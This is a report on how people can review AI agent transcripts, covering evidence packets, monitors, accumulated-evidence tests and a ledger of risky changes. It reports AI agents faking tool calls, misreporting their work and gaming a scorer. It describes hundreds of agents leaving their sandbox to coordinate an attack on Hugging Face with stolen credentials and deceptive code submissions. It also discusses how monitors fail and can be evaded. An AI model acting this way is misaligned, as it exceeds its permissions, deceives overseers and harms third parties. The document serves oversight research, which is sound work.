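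Annotators marked the smallest set of entries in each session that proved a description of what the agent decided and why it mattered. Each entry had to be needed to prove some part of that description. One or two entries were enough in every session, although the sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens.

That figure partly reflects the annotation rules. If two entries weren't enough to prove the description, the annotators narrowed it. They chose evidence only from what came after the user's latest request, and they treated the user's messages as background rather than evidence. So the result suggests that a reviewer may need very little of the transcript to establish what an agent did, but may need more, including earlier entries, to decide whether the agent had permission. The annotation was otherwise careful. Language models wrote the first drafts, reviewers changed the evidence in 36 of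 the 100 sessions, and a second independent review agreed with the result in 93.

The researchers' method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, links each user demand to the agent's actions and responses to it. It uses explicit signs, such as a shared identifier or a reply link, and then groups the linked entries by task. An ordinary program does this without a language model. For transcripts, the graph keeps every task and changes only the arrangement, so these results don't test what happens when a program leaves entries out.

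The table compares the graph with the same sessions in their original order. The "entry found" columns give the share of sessions in which the model cited at least one of the marked entries. The decision score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model's description matched the annotators'.

| Model | Entry found, original order | Entry found, graph | Decision score, original order | Decision score, graph |
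|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% | 57% | 0.460 | 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 58% | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 60% | 0.415 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% | 0.258 | 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% | 0.420 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% | 0.443 | 0.518 |

All eight models found a marked entry in more sessions with the graph, with gains of 3 to 12 sessions out of 100. A gain of three or four sessions could be chance for any one model, but chance is less likely to explain improvement in all eight. GPT-5.6 Terra described the decision slightly less well with the graph, and the evidence it cited scored lower overall.

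Rearranging the entries helped most in long sessions. Sun and colleagues divided the sessions into thirds by length and averaged the results of three models. In the original order, the models found a marked entry in 66.7% of the shortest sessions but only 42.2% of the longest, which had a median of about 86,000 tokens. With the graph, they found one in 53% of the longest sessions. Results in the shorter sessions were mixed, and two of the three models did worse with the graph in one of the shorter groups. The long sessions may also have been harder for reasons other than length.

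Finding the evidence didn't guarantee that a model understood it. The same three models got between 55 and 66 of the 100 decisions wrong or incomplete, depending on the model and who scored it. In each of these failures, the marked entries were in the model's input.

False alarms also remained common. A separate test used 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. The graph cut GLM-5.3's false alarm rate from 36% to 16% while its detection rate rose from 46% to 54%, but GPT-5.6 Luna still raised an alarm in 84% of the sessions where none was needed.

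Other parts of AgentMonBench use code instead of transcripts, and there the graph does leave material out. In one test, researchers planted five changes in each of 100 software projects, each breaking a documented behaviour without failing the project's existing tests. With the graph, the model saw code that matched the documentation, along with code directly linked to it. All eight models located the planted changes more accurately with the graph than by searching the files themselves. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse with the graph on a related task, spotting behaviour that the documentation no longer mentioned.

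In the two code tests, omitting the relevant file or passage from the model's input caused between 19% and 31% of the failures that Sun and colleagues examined with one of their scoring models. A program that builds review windows will also sometimes drop decisive entries.

### An evidence packet for the reviewer

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for presenting the relevant entries to a person once a program has found them. In many of its tests, a simulated user tries to talk an agent into breaking a policy, for example by sending a confidential report outside the company. Automated checks settle most cases, and a human reviewer receives a short evidence packet for the rest. The table applies the packet's fields to the branch deletion.

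| Part of the packet | What it would contain for the branch deletion |
|---|---|
| Objective and policy | The user's request to clean up old branches, and any team rule about deleting from the server |
| Disputed part of the transcript | The user's messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls and their outputs |
| State | The branches before and after the deletion, and a list of the 12 that disappeared |
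| Automated verdicts | The result of the rule-based check, two judges' verdicts with their confidence, and the reason they disagree |

The reviewer then fills in a form with a verdict, the identifiers of the entries that support it, a short reason and a confidence level. Separate questions cover whether the action finished, whether it broke the policy and whether a technical fault interfered. If the server had been down and the deletion had failed, the reviewer could record that no conclusive outcome was possible. The form records this separately from the reviewer's uncertainty about a finished run.

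The record of the state is the most useful part of the template. To verify an agent's statement "I shared the report", Asif and colleagues look for the tool call and for a change in who can open the report. Their software also stores a fingerprint of the simulated environment before and after each step, then replays the run to check that the fingerprints match. A similar record would expose faked tool calls like those METR found, provided the agent can't alter it.

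One of their attacks uses an approval that was valid earlier in the run but has since lapsed. A packet should therefore show whether an approval was still in force when the agent acted, as well as the message that gave it.

The template needs changes for long transcripts. Its disputed part is a continuous range of turns, which is reasonable in runs that average 14.7 turns. In a run of several hundred steps, the packet should instead contain the entries from the dependency search, each with its step number and a link to its place in the transcript. The automated verdicts should also move to a later page, which the reviewer sees only after giving a first verdict.

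### Dependencies that include everything

Backward searches sometimes return nearly the whole record. Weiser sliced a 15-line routine for multiplying matrices, and the slices averaged all 15 lines because almost every line affected the result. In a compiler with about 500 statements, the same 115 statements appeared in every substantial slice.

Transcripts have similar hubs, such as a settings file that nearly every command reads. If a dozen steps have edited that file, each command appears to depend on all of them. The program can list such shared items once, at the top of the packet, and trace them further only if the flagged action changed them or used an unusual part of them. In the branch case, a one-line note that the agent used the project's normal key would be enough.

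A limit on depth also helps. Sun and colleagues followed one, two and three links from the starting point in their code tests, and going further didn't consistently improve the results. This only weakly supports stopping early with transcripts, since the branch example needed two rounds. It would be safer to print the nearest entries in full and shorten each more distant one to a single line with a link.

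Labelling the links between steps can shorten the excerpt further. *FALAT* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed runs, separates the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on. It then checks whether correcting a candidate step would have led to the right result. If 30 of an agent's steps used a faulty list of branches, the reviewer needs to see the step that created the list and the deletion that relied on it, but can skip most of the others.

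### Influences that no log records

An agent's model reads everything in its context each time it chooses an action, so any earlier entry could have influenced the choice. Suppose a web page at step 40 contains a planted instruction to delete old data, and the agent deletes some branches at step 300. If the page never named the branches, nothing in the log connects the two steps.

*CausalFlow* (2026), another system for diagnosing failures, shows how hard it is to choose which dependencies between steps to record. Its software logs explicit dependencies, such as a tool's output depending on the call that produced it, but its formal model treats each step as depending on all the steps before it. The formal model is closer to how a language model works, but an excerpt based on it would include the whole transcript up to the flagged action.

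The same system can partly remedy this by replacing one step with an alternative and running the rest again. If the agent doesn't delete the branches without the web page, the page probably influenced the deletion. The rerun has to use a copy of the server. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, investigators would also need several reruns with the page and several without it. This is too slow for every flag, but it may be worth doing when the damage is serious and the logged links don't explain the action.

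Reruns show what influenced the agent, but not what it should have taken into account and didn't. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the transcript contained evidence contradicting the agents' mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it.

A search that follows only what the action used can miss such evidence for the same reason it misses an ignored prohibition. The program should also search the whole transcript for every mention of the action's targets. In the branch case, it would search for each of the 12 deleted names and find a note at step 90 that reads "old-reports feeds the nightly build", even if the agent never used the note.

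Some facts never enter the transcript because the agent didn't look them up. In 25 of the 95 runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as a lookup result that the agent made up or a placeholder that it passed to a tool as if it were real. In cases like these, the missing fact has to come from outside the transcript. For example, software can check the server for whether a branch had been merged by the time of the deletion, then add the answer to the packet, labeled as something the agent hadn't seen.

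It also helps to list the checks a careful person would make before that kind of action and mark the ones the agent skipped. For deleting a branch, the list might cover whether the branch had been merged, who last changed it and whether a backup existed. Somebody has to write these lists in advance, and they won't cover unusual actions.

### Summaries that drop the decisive line

A summary can make a packet much shorter, but whoever writes it has to know which detail matters. "The agent listed the branches on the server and saved the old ones to a file" accurately summarizes steps 3 and 4 but leaves out that one of the branches was Priya's.

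Sun and colleagues give examples from agents' own final reports. In one, an agent had to speed up a series of experiments and then confirm that the software could still reach an outside service. It reported that the connection test had passed, but the test had reused a stored response, and the log showed no live request to the service. In another, an agent comparing two methods on 24 problems switched to a backup way of running them when the normal one failed. It reported the switch but not that the backup changed how the software generated random numbers, which made the comparison less fair. The new method still won after a corrected rerun, but nobody could have known that from the report.

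When the researchers gave the agent their evidence tools and required it to review its work, it found and disclosed both problems. They ran each case once with the tools and once without, so these cases are examples and don't show how often the tools help.

Linking each statement in a summary to its source lets the reviewer check it, but the linked interface in Microsoft's study didn't help people catch more wrong answers. The packet should therefore quote the relevant lines. A program can copy every line of a tool's output that names one of the action's targets, and state how many lines it left out. For step 3, it would print the 12 rows for the deleted branches, including the one with Priya's name, and say that it left out the other 31.

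## Harm spread over many steps, sessions or agents

A dependency search starts from a flagged action, so it can't help when nobody has flagged anything. Suppose two agents work for three weeks to speed up a company's sales reports. In the first week, one agent asks for permission to read the customer database and gets it. In the second, it copies 3,500 customer records into a test folder, while the other agent switches off an alert that keeps interrupting the tests. In the third, the first agent gives an outside contractor access to the test folder so he can check a report's layout.

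A reviewer who saw any one of these actions with the ten steps before it would probably approve it, because developers do such things all the time. But an agent turned off an alert that might have prevented what followed, and together the actions exposed 3,500 customers' details to an outsider. This is distributed harm, which results from many steps that each look harmless on their own. It can happen without a plan, since the agents may have had a sensible reason for each step and never considered the combination. An automated judge that scores one step at a time may find nothing to flag.

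### Laws that add up separate acts

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) concerned a Border Patrol agent who stopped a driver on a remote unpaved road in Arizona and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana. The agent had several small reasons for suspicion. Smugglers used that route, the driver seemed likely to pass through during a change of shift, and the agent thought the people in the vehicle had reacted strangely to him. An appeals court considered these reasons separately. It gave seven of the agent's observations no weight, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, and found that the rest didn't justify the stop.

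The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices held that judges must consider the observations together, even though each one could have had an innocent explanation, and rejected what they called "divide-and-conquer analysis".

The same mistake appears in the U.S. Supreme Court case *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026). A police officer answered a call about a suspicious vehicle at two in the morning. As he pulled up, two people ran from a car, and the driver began to reverse with a rear door still open. A local appeals court set aside the call and the passengers' running, and held that the late hour and the car's slight movement didn't justify stopping the driver. The justices reversed because the appeals court had ignored the most revealing fact.

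Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that any readable judgment has to go through the facts one at a time and give some of them no weight. A reviewer judging an agent's steps has to do the same. This causes no error if the reviewer gives each weak fact a small weight and adds them up afterwards, but the total will be wrong if the reviewer rounds all those weights down to zero first.

These cases also limit how much a pattern can prove. An officer must have a specific, objective reason to suspect a particular person, and the justices repeated in 2026 that being near suspects doesn't alone justify a search. Reasonable suspicion permits only a brief stop, and prosecutors must still prove a crime. Likewise, a suspicious pattern in an agent's steps should be enough to open a review but not to decide it.

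American banking law goes further and makes one kind of pattern a crime. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a drug dealer with $45,000 might make five deposits of $9,000, each legal on its own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains that several appeals courts didn't treat such schemes as crimes, which led Congress to ban them in 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, splitting up transactions is an offence only if the person does it "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 a day because that is what the shop takes in is innocent.

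In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant also knew that splitting deposits was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, but prosecutors must still prove purpose, which is the main protection against punishing someone for a coincidence.

That protection has sometimes failed in practice. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the US tax service, announced an audit in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the money came from a legal source in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where auditors could determine the source.

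Earning the money legally isn't a complete defence, because people can still split up their deposits to avoid a report. But investigators generally relied on the pattern of deposits without first asking the owners about it. TIGTA began the audit after press reports that owners had to prove their innocence to recover seized money, and that many gave up.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve and other regulators told banks that deposits near $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. According to *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank has to report them only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the rules.

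Stalking laws also cover acts that are often legal on their own, such as waiting in a street or sending flowers. The US federal offence requires a "course of conduct", which the statute defines as two or more acts that show a "continuity of purpose", so two chance meetings don't count. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant had a hostile intent, such as to harass or intimidate, and that the conduct caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, serious fear or distress.

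A reviewer may be unable to establish an agent's purpose, and may not need to, because the company has to close the test folder whether or not anyone meant to expose it. The reviewer can more easily check whether the steps are connected, for instance by the same data or the same outsider, and whether the authorised task explains them. The reviewer should also ask the user about a pattern before condemning it. The tax investigators often failed to ask the owners.

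### How weak evidence accumulates

Statisticians have an exact way to add up evidence that is too weak to matter one piece at a time. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that a run follows some harmful pattern, and $H_0$ the hypothesis that it is ordinary work. If $x_i$ is what the agent did at step $i$, the log-likelihood ratio of that step is

$$l_i = \ln \frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_0)}$$

It is positive if the step is more common in harmful runs and negative if it is more common in ordinary ones. The unit is the nat. If the steps are independent, the evidence from $n$ of them is the running sum $L_n = l_1 + \dots + l_n$, and

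$$\ln(\text{odds after } n \text{ steps}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + L_n$$

Suppose there is one harmful run for every 1,000 ordinary ones, and each step provides 0.05 nats of evidence of harm. The table shows how the odds change.

| Steps considered | Total evidence | Odds that the run is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 nat | 2.7 to 1,000 |
| 60 | 3 nats | 20 to 1,000 |
| 138 | 6.9 nats | about even |
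| 200 | 10 nats | 22 to 1 |

A reviewer who sees only 20 steps would be right to approve the run on that evidence, because the odds of harm are still tiny, but would miss the harm. Reaching even odds of harm takes $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats of evidence, or about 138 steps.

Real steps differ in how much evidence they provide. Suppose a third of the steps in harmful runs handle customer data, compared with a fifth in ordinary runs. A step that handles customer data then adds $\ln(0.333/0.2) = 0.51$ nats of evidence that the run is harmful, and any other step adds $\ln(0.667/0.8) = -0.18$. The average is about 0.05 nats per step in a harmful run and −0.04 in an ordinary one. In 20 steps, a harmful run has on average about seven that handle customer data and an ordinary run has four, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. In 138 steps, the averages are 46 and 28, and the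 counts for the two kinds of run seldom overlap.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop collecting evidence of this kind. His sequential test needs a tolerable false alarm rate $\alpha$ and a tolerable miss rate $\beta$. The tester adds up the evidence step by step and raises an alarm as soon as

$$L_n \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

or accepts the run as ordinary as soon as

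$$L_n \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The tester keeps going while the accumulated evidence stays between those limits. If the tester tolerates false alarms on one ordinary run in 1,000 and misses on one harmful run in 10, the limits are 6.8 and −2.3. If each step adds 0.05 nats of evidence, the alarm comes after 136 steps.

Wald's test works well for a batch of goods that is either sound or defective from the start. But an agent might do ordinary work for 500 steps before anything goes wrong, and by then Wald's test would probably have accepted the run and stopped. Continuing the sum wouldn't help much, because the 500 ordinary steps would have pushed it down to about −22, and it would take almost 600 harmful steps to raise it to the alarm threshold.

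In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts from $S_0 = 0$ and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + l_n)$$

An alarm goes off when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose an agent handles customer data in the second, fourth and fifth of five steps. The total after each step is 0, 0.51, 0.33, 0.84 and 1.35. Ordinary steps can offset recent suspicious ones, but an agent can't build up credit through good behaviour to use later.

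CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on any long enough record. If its assumptions hold, the average number of ordinary steps before a false alarm is at least $e^h$. With $h$ at 6.9, that guarantees an average of 1,000 steps, so a company whose agents take a million steps a day could get as many as 1,000 false alarms daily. Doubling $h$ to 13.8 raises the guaranteed average to a million steps, or at most about one false alarm a day, but detecting the harmful pattern then takes about 276 steps instead of 138.

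### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that each step provides separate evidence. If a faulty connection makes an agent retry the same database query 40 times, CUSUM adds about 20 nats, although the agent made only one decision. The formal remedy is to measure how surprising each step is given all the earlier ones, but that requires a detailed model of both ordinary and harmful work. A simpler remedy is to count a run of identical retries as one event.

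The tester also has to know what the harmful pattern looks like. The score on a test for mishandled customer data will stay near zero while an agent weakens a server's security settings. Running ten tests for ten patterns covers more kinds of harm, though still not those nobody has thought of, and it produces more false alarms. Keeping the overall number of false alarms about the same requires raising each threshold by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, which adds another 46 steps to the delay at 0.05 nats a step.

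An inaccurate baseline for ordinary work also causes errors. If a third of a billing team's normal steps handle customer data, a test based on the lower company-wide rate will eventually flag every agent on that team. The test has to compare each agent's steps with those from similar tasks.

The sum is also worthless unless it includes the steps that count against the suspicion, because a sum of the suspicious steps alone can only rise.

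An agent that tries to avoid detection may change its behaviour to fit whatever the test treats as ordinary. The figures above are therefore most useful for harm that builds up by accident or carelessness, and are optimistic for harm that an agent is trying to hide.

### A ledger of what has changed

Few companies could estimate a log-likelihood ratio for every step their agents take. A more practical method is to keep a running ledger of the changes that make serious harm possible, mainly permissions gained, data moved and safeguards changed. The ledger continues across sessions and covers every agent working on the same systems. For the sales reports, it might look like this:

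| Week | Agent | Change | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Gains permission to read the customer database | One new permission |
| 2 | First | Copies customer records to the test folder | 3,500 records outside the database |
| 2 | Second | Switches off an alert | One safeguard off |
| 3 | First | Gives a contractor access to the test folder | An outsider can read 3,500 records |

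A rule could trigger a review whenever customer records become available to an outsider while a safeguard is off. The fourth entry would meet that condition. The reviewer would see all four entries, each with a link to its transcript, and could trace backwards from each one as described in the previous section.

The ledger's entries should come from the database, the file store and the permission system, not from the agents' descriptions of their work. The ledger should also record reversals. If the second agent had turned the alert back on after its tests, the reviewer would need to know, and the rule might not have applied. Software should link entries by the data and systems involved as well as by agent, because a new agent may start each morning with no record of what the last one did.

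Somebody also has to decide how long an entry counts. If old entries never lapse, almost every long project will eventually trigger a review. If they fade too quickly, slow harm can never trigger one. Suppose the software keeps a discounted total, $s_t = \gamma s_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the new suspicion at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $u_t$ is always the same value $u$, the total can never exceed

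$$\frac{u}{1-\gamma}$$

With $u = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 0.5, so an alarm set at 1 would never go off, however long the run continues. For permissions and exposed data, it therefore makes more sense to keep an entry until somebody reverses the change than to let it fade with time.

The ledger's main practical problem is false alarms. An agent moving a company to a new database will gain permissions, copy millions of records and switch off some safeguards, all with the owner's approval. If one project in 1,000 contains distributed harm, rules that catch 90% of those projects and wrongly flag 2% of the rest would pick out about 21 projects in every 1,000, of which about one would be harmful. At two hours for each whole sequence, a reviewer would spend roughly 42 hours on them. Rules that take account of the authorised task would remove many of these false alarms, for example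 by allowing an agent to move data during a database migration but not during a spelling correction.

A ledger also intrudes on people's privacy because it links records that used to be separate. Someone with access to it could work out which employee was investigating a colleague, or that a user who asked an assistant about a medical bill on Monday had looked for a lawyer on Thursday. Recording the type and amount of data moved, rather than its contents, avoids some of this. The company can also replace names with codes and let reviewers see the names only after a rule triggers a review. Deleting entries after 30 days would protect people further but hide harm that took 90 days to build up.

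The ledger's benefits seem to outweigh its drawbacks where agents have lasting access to valuable systems, because most entries there describe the systems rather than people's private lives. The ledger is much harder to justify for a personal assistant that can only answer questions.

### Testing monitors that keep track of a run

There is some evidence that judging steps one at a time misses gradual departures from a task. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied runs in which an agent drifted towards goals such as copying out data or deleting logs, using only legitimate tools. They tried nine ways of scoring individual steps, each with three language models. The best combination scored a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 73.5% of the time (its AUC), compared with 50% for guessing.

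The researchers then had models score each run on whether the agent had stayed within its role, was still pursuing the user's goal and had evidence for what it did. The AUC rose to between 97% and 99%. The second method used different questions as well as more of the run, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

Their full monitor works while the agent is running. It lists in advance what the task requires, tracks which requirements the agent has met, and keeps a discounted total of departures from the task, like the one above. They tested it on 248 runs in computer use, finance and medical records. With the two larger models, it scored above 93% on F1, the combined measure of precision and recall used earlier, for runs that drifted from the task. It raised false alarms on at most 4.2% of harmless runs in each area, or up to about 420 per 10,000.

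The monitor did much worse on runs where the agent appeared to be checking its work but left requirements unmet or carried on after finishing. F1 scores ranged from 0% to 98% across models and areas, with a median of 18%. The monitor did best in computer use, where a change on the screen usually shows that a task is complete. In finance and medical records, pointless checking looked much like careful checking.

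He and colleagues also tested judges that other researchers had designed to find safety risks. Some saw one step, some saw three and one saw the complete record, but each detected almost none of these harder cases. The comparison is weak because these judges were designed for another purpose, but it suggests that a longer record helps little if the judge isn't comparing it with the task. Similarly, the judge in the StepShield results described earlier did little better with all the earlier steps than with none.

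Both studies used short runs. The runs in He and colleagues' study averaged 7.9 steps, and each had a single agent working on one task. The results therefore support keeping track of the task during a run, but they don't show how well a ledger would work over several weeks or across many agents.

### When one transcript is the wrong unit

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these tests. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. About 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over several days, and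 that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

The agents divided up the work. One found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day it found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, and another agent repeated the method and published it. A third agent ran its own code on the company's servers, and several agents assigned jobs to the rest. Most of the agents were trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

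The harm in this case was only partly distributed, because some steps were plainly wrong on their own. A reviewer could condemn the use of stolen credentials after reading a few lines. Other steps make sense only as part of the group's work. Some agents deliberately crashed the software they were supposed to break into, to test whether an easier version would load in its place, even though this would probably ruin their own chances. From the commands alone, this looks like a clumsy mistake. The messages show that these agents were volunteers, recruited by other agents because they had little of their budget left and so had less to lose.

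No worker's transcript would show the size of the operation either. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR's investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that coordinator. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader worried that staff who handle alerts from hundreds of agents may see nothing in any individual transcript showing that the agents are working together.

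Selecting transcripts by searching for suspicious content can miss most of an attack, as the investigators' first set did. OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find who had written only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them to their authors.

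OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the message board, suspicious or not, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. When the investigators drew another 100 random messages, they traced 99 to an agent in the set, though for six of those they couldn't find the exact action. Many transcripts had small gaps, so METR estimates that the set contained a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Searching for mentions of a shared resource worked much better than searching for signs of an attack, but it was possible only because somebody had already found the board.

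The investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts themselves, so they had the model GPT-5.6 Sol go through all of them 12 times, looking on each pass for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. The model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated entries along with a random selection, and wrote reports. The investigators checked selected passages by hand. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and for several passes the investigators didn't have time to read much of it.

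The choice of question strongly affected what these searches found. An early search for deception missed the faked tool calls. A later search for transcript tampering led the investigators to 96 transcripts containing faked calls, but it still missed at least one agent that they knew had faked them. A ledger has the same weakness, because it records only the kinds of change that somebody thought to include.

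The AI analysts also tended to accept the agents' own view of events. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because the agent had approval from the message board, but that approval came from other agents, which had no authority to give it. A reviewer who follows permissions across several transcripts has to trace each one back to a person entitled to grant it.

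Putting the events in order was difficult too, because the transcripts didn't record the time of each action. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could make an agent appear to have acted on a message before anyone wrote it. Logging every action against a common clock would avoid this problem with almost no overhead.

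An earlier warning had come from the shared system, not from a transcript. On July 4, agents sent so much traffic through the package store that it stopped working, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy on July 6 and approved new experiments on July 7. By July 8, agents were leaving messages in the new copy. Counting unusual entries in the store across all agents might have led someone to the new message board before the attack began on July 11.

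A reviewer can investigate the agents as a group and still reach a separate verdict on each one. Using the message board was unauthorised, but about 500 of the agents that used it didn't join the attack. Some may have stopped running before it started, and at least one recognised the activity as malicious and chose to stay out. The group's record shows what the attack was and how it developed, but to judge an individual agent, the reviewer also needs to know what that agent had read and what it did next.

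## A procedure for setting and widening the window

METR's investigators had six days and $400,000 worth of computing to study one incident. A team with a daily queue of flags has a few minutes for each, so it needs a rule for how much of the transcript to show at first and when to show more. The procedure below is a new proposal that combines the findings above. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers in its examples are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

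### What a window costs

The expected loss of a review window $w$ adds up the costs of misses, false alarms and reading time:

$$L(w) = p\,m(w)\,C_m + (1-p)\,f(w)\,C_f + c\,t(w)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the flagged action was harmful or unauthorised. Reviewers who see $w$ miss harmful or unauthorised actions at rate $m(w)$ and raise false alarms at rate $f(w)$. A miss costs $C_m$, a false alarm costs $C_f$, and reading takes $t(w)$ minutes at a cost of $c$ per minute. If the queue is longer than the reviewers can finish, $c$ should be higher than their wage per minute, because each extra minute spent on one flag leaves less time for the others.

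It makes sense to widen the window from $w$ to $w'$ if

$$p\,[m(w)-m(w')]\,C_m + (1-p)\,[f(w)-f(w')]\,C_f > c\,[t(w')-t(w)]$$

The left side is the expected benefit of making fewer mistakes, and the right side is the burden of the extra reading. The decision theorist Ronald Howard worked out the general theory in 1966, defining the value of information as the most a decision-maker should pay to learn it before deciding.

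Suppose one flag in ten is a real violation, and the team measures every loss in minutes of a reviewer's time. With a short packet, reviewers miss 30% of violations and condemn 10% of acceptable actions. A wider window takes 30 minutes longer to read and cuts those rates to 20% and 5%. If a false alarm causes a loss of 100 minutes and a miss causes a loss of $C_m$ minutes, widening saves an average of $0.01\,C_m + 4.5$ minutes per flag. That exceeds the 30 minutes of extra reading only if a miss causes a loss of more than 2,550 minutes, or 42.5 hours. By this rule, the reviewer should read more about a deletion that may have destroyed two weeks of a colleague's work, but not about one that an administrator can undo in ten minutes.

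The probability of harm, $p$, might rise to 40% if the reviewer can't find anything the user wrote that covers the action. Widening would then be worthwhile if a miss would lose more than about 11 hours.

The result also depends heavily on the penalties the team assigns to false alarms and misses. Turan set the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and for a miss at 5 or 50, depending on the danger. The policy with the lowest penalty was then to send almost every action to a person, partly because the calculation assumed the person made no mistakes. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the answer. A team should therefore write down its penalties in advance and check whether halving or doubling any of them would change what it does.

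When Anthropic graded real sessions, a model scored the flagged ones for severity, from 0 for something fully reversible in the user's own workspace to 10 for company-wide, irreversible harm. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. The model separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic used the scores to compare approval methods, but the severity score could also serve as a rough first guide to $C_m$, and the request score as a first guide to $p$.

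Howard's theory assumes that free information never hurts, but some automated judges did worse with more to read, and reviewers may too. The miss rates in the formula therefore have to be measured. Two pieces of information can also be decisive together even if each is worthless alone, like the file of names and the listing of authors in the longer branch example. A reviewer who considered adding only one of these might decide that it wasn't worth reading, so it is better to widen the window in large, fixed amounts than one entry at a time.

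### Three sizes of window

| Window | Contents | Used for | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First packet | The user's request, limits on the agent's authority, the action, the entries it depended on, and its effects | Every flag | 5 minutes |
| Wider window | All the user's messages, every mention of the action's targets, the agent's account, and related sessions | Flags that meet a trigger | 30 minutes more |
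| Full reading | The whole transcript and any added facts | Serious findings and random audits | 3 hours more |

At average speed, a reviewer can read about 1,200 words of prose in five minutes. Reviewers also need time to think, so the first packet should probably be about 600 words. It should show the user's exact request next to a plain explanation of what the command would change. As in sequential unmasking, the command's actual effects go on a second page, which the reviewer opens after recording a first verdict.

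Four triggers open the wider window:

| Trigger | When it applies | What to read first |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear consent | The reviewer can't point to words from the user that cover the change, or an approval may have lapsed | All the user's messages, then the user's answer to a direct question |
| Irreversible harm | Nobody can restore the previous state, for example because the agent published private data | What the agent knew about the target, and the checks it skipped |
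| Disputed reading | Two reviewers disagree, or a second reader finds an omitted entry that could change the verdict | The entries that each side relies on, and the steps around them |
| Ledger alert | The ledger of permissions, data and safeguards links the action to other risky changes | The linked changes and the transcripts behind them |

Asif and colleagues point out that an approval can lapse when the recipient changes as well as when it expires. For example, permission to send a report to a colleague doesn't cover sending it to a contractor later.

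A disagreement between the reviewer and the automated judge that raised the flag should not count as a dispute. Otherwise, every action the reviewer cleared would have to be reviewed again with the wider window. Low confidence is a good reason to read more, but reviewers should not stop just because they feel confident, since the programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident too.

A finding is serious if acting on it would be hard to undo, such as by reporting an incident to a regulator, shutting down a system people depend on, or adding the case to a collection used to test other agents. Clearing an action that may have exposed thousands of customers' details is also serious, because nobody is likely to look at it again.

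### What the reviewer can do

No set of triggers will cover every case, so the reviewer should be able to open any part of the transcript without asking permission. The software should record which parts they open. If reviewers keep opening the same kind of entry, the first packet should include it.

Reviewers also need a "cannot tell" verdict. A reviewer who gives it on the first packet gets the wider window. If the reviewer still can't tell, the team can ask the user or have the full transcript read, depending on how much is at stake. If the answer is still unclear after a full reading, "cannot tell" is the final verdict, and the team should undo whatever damage it can and keep the case out of any collection of settled violations. Some reviewers may use "cannot tell" to avoid difficult decisions, which the team can check by mixing in cases with known answers.

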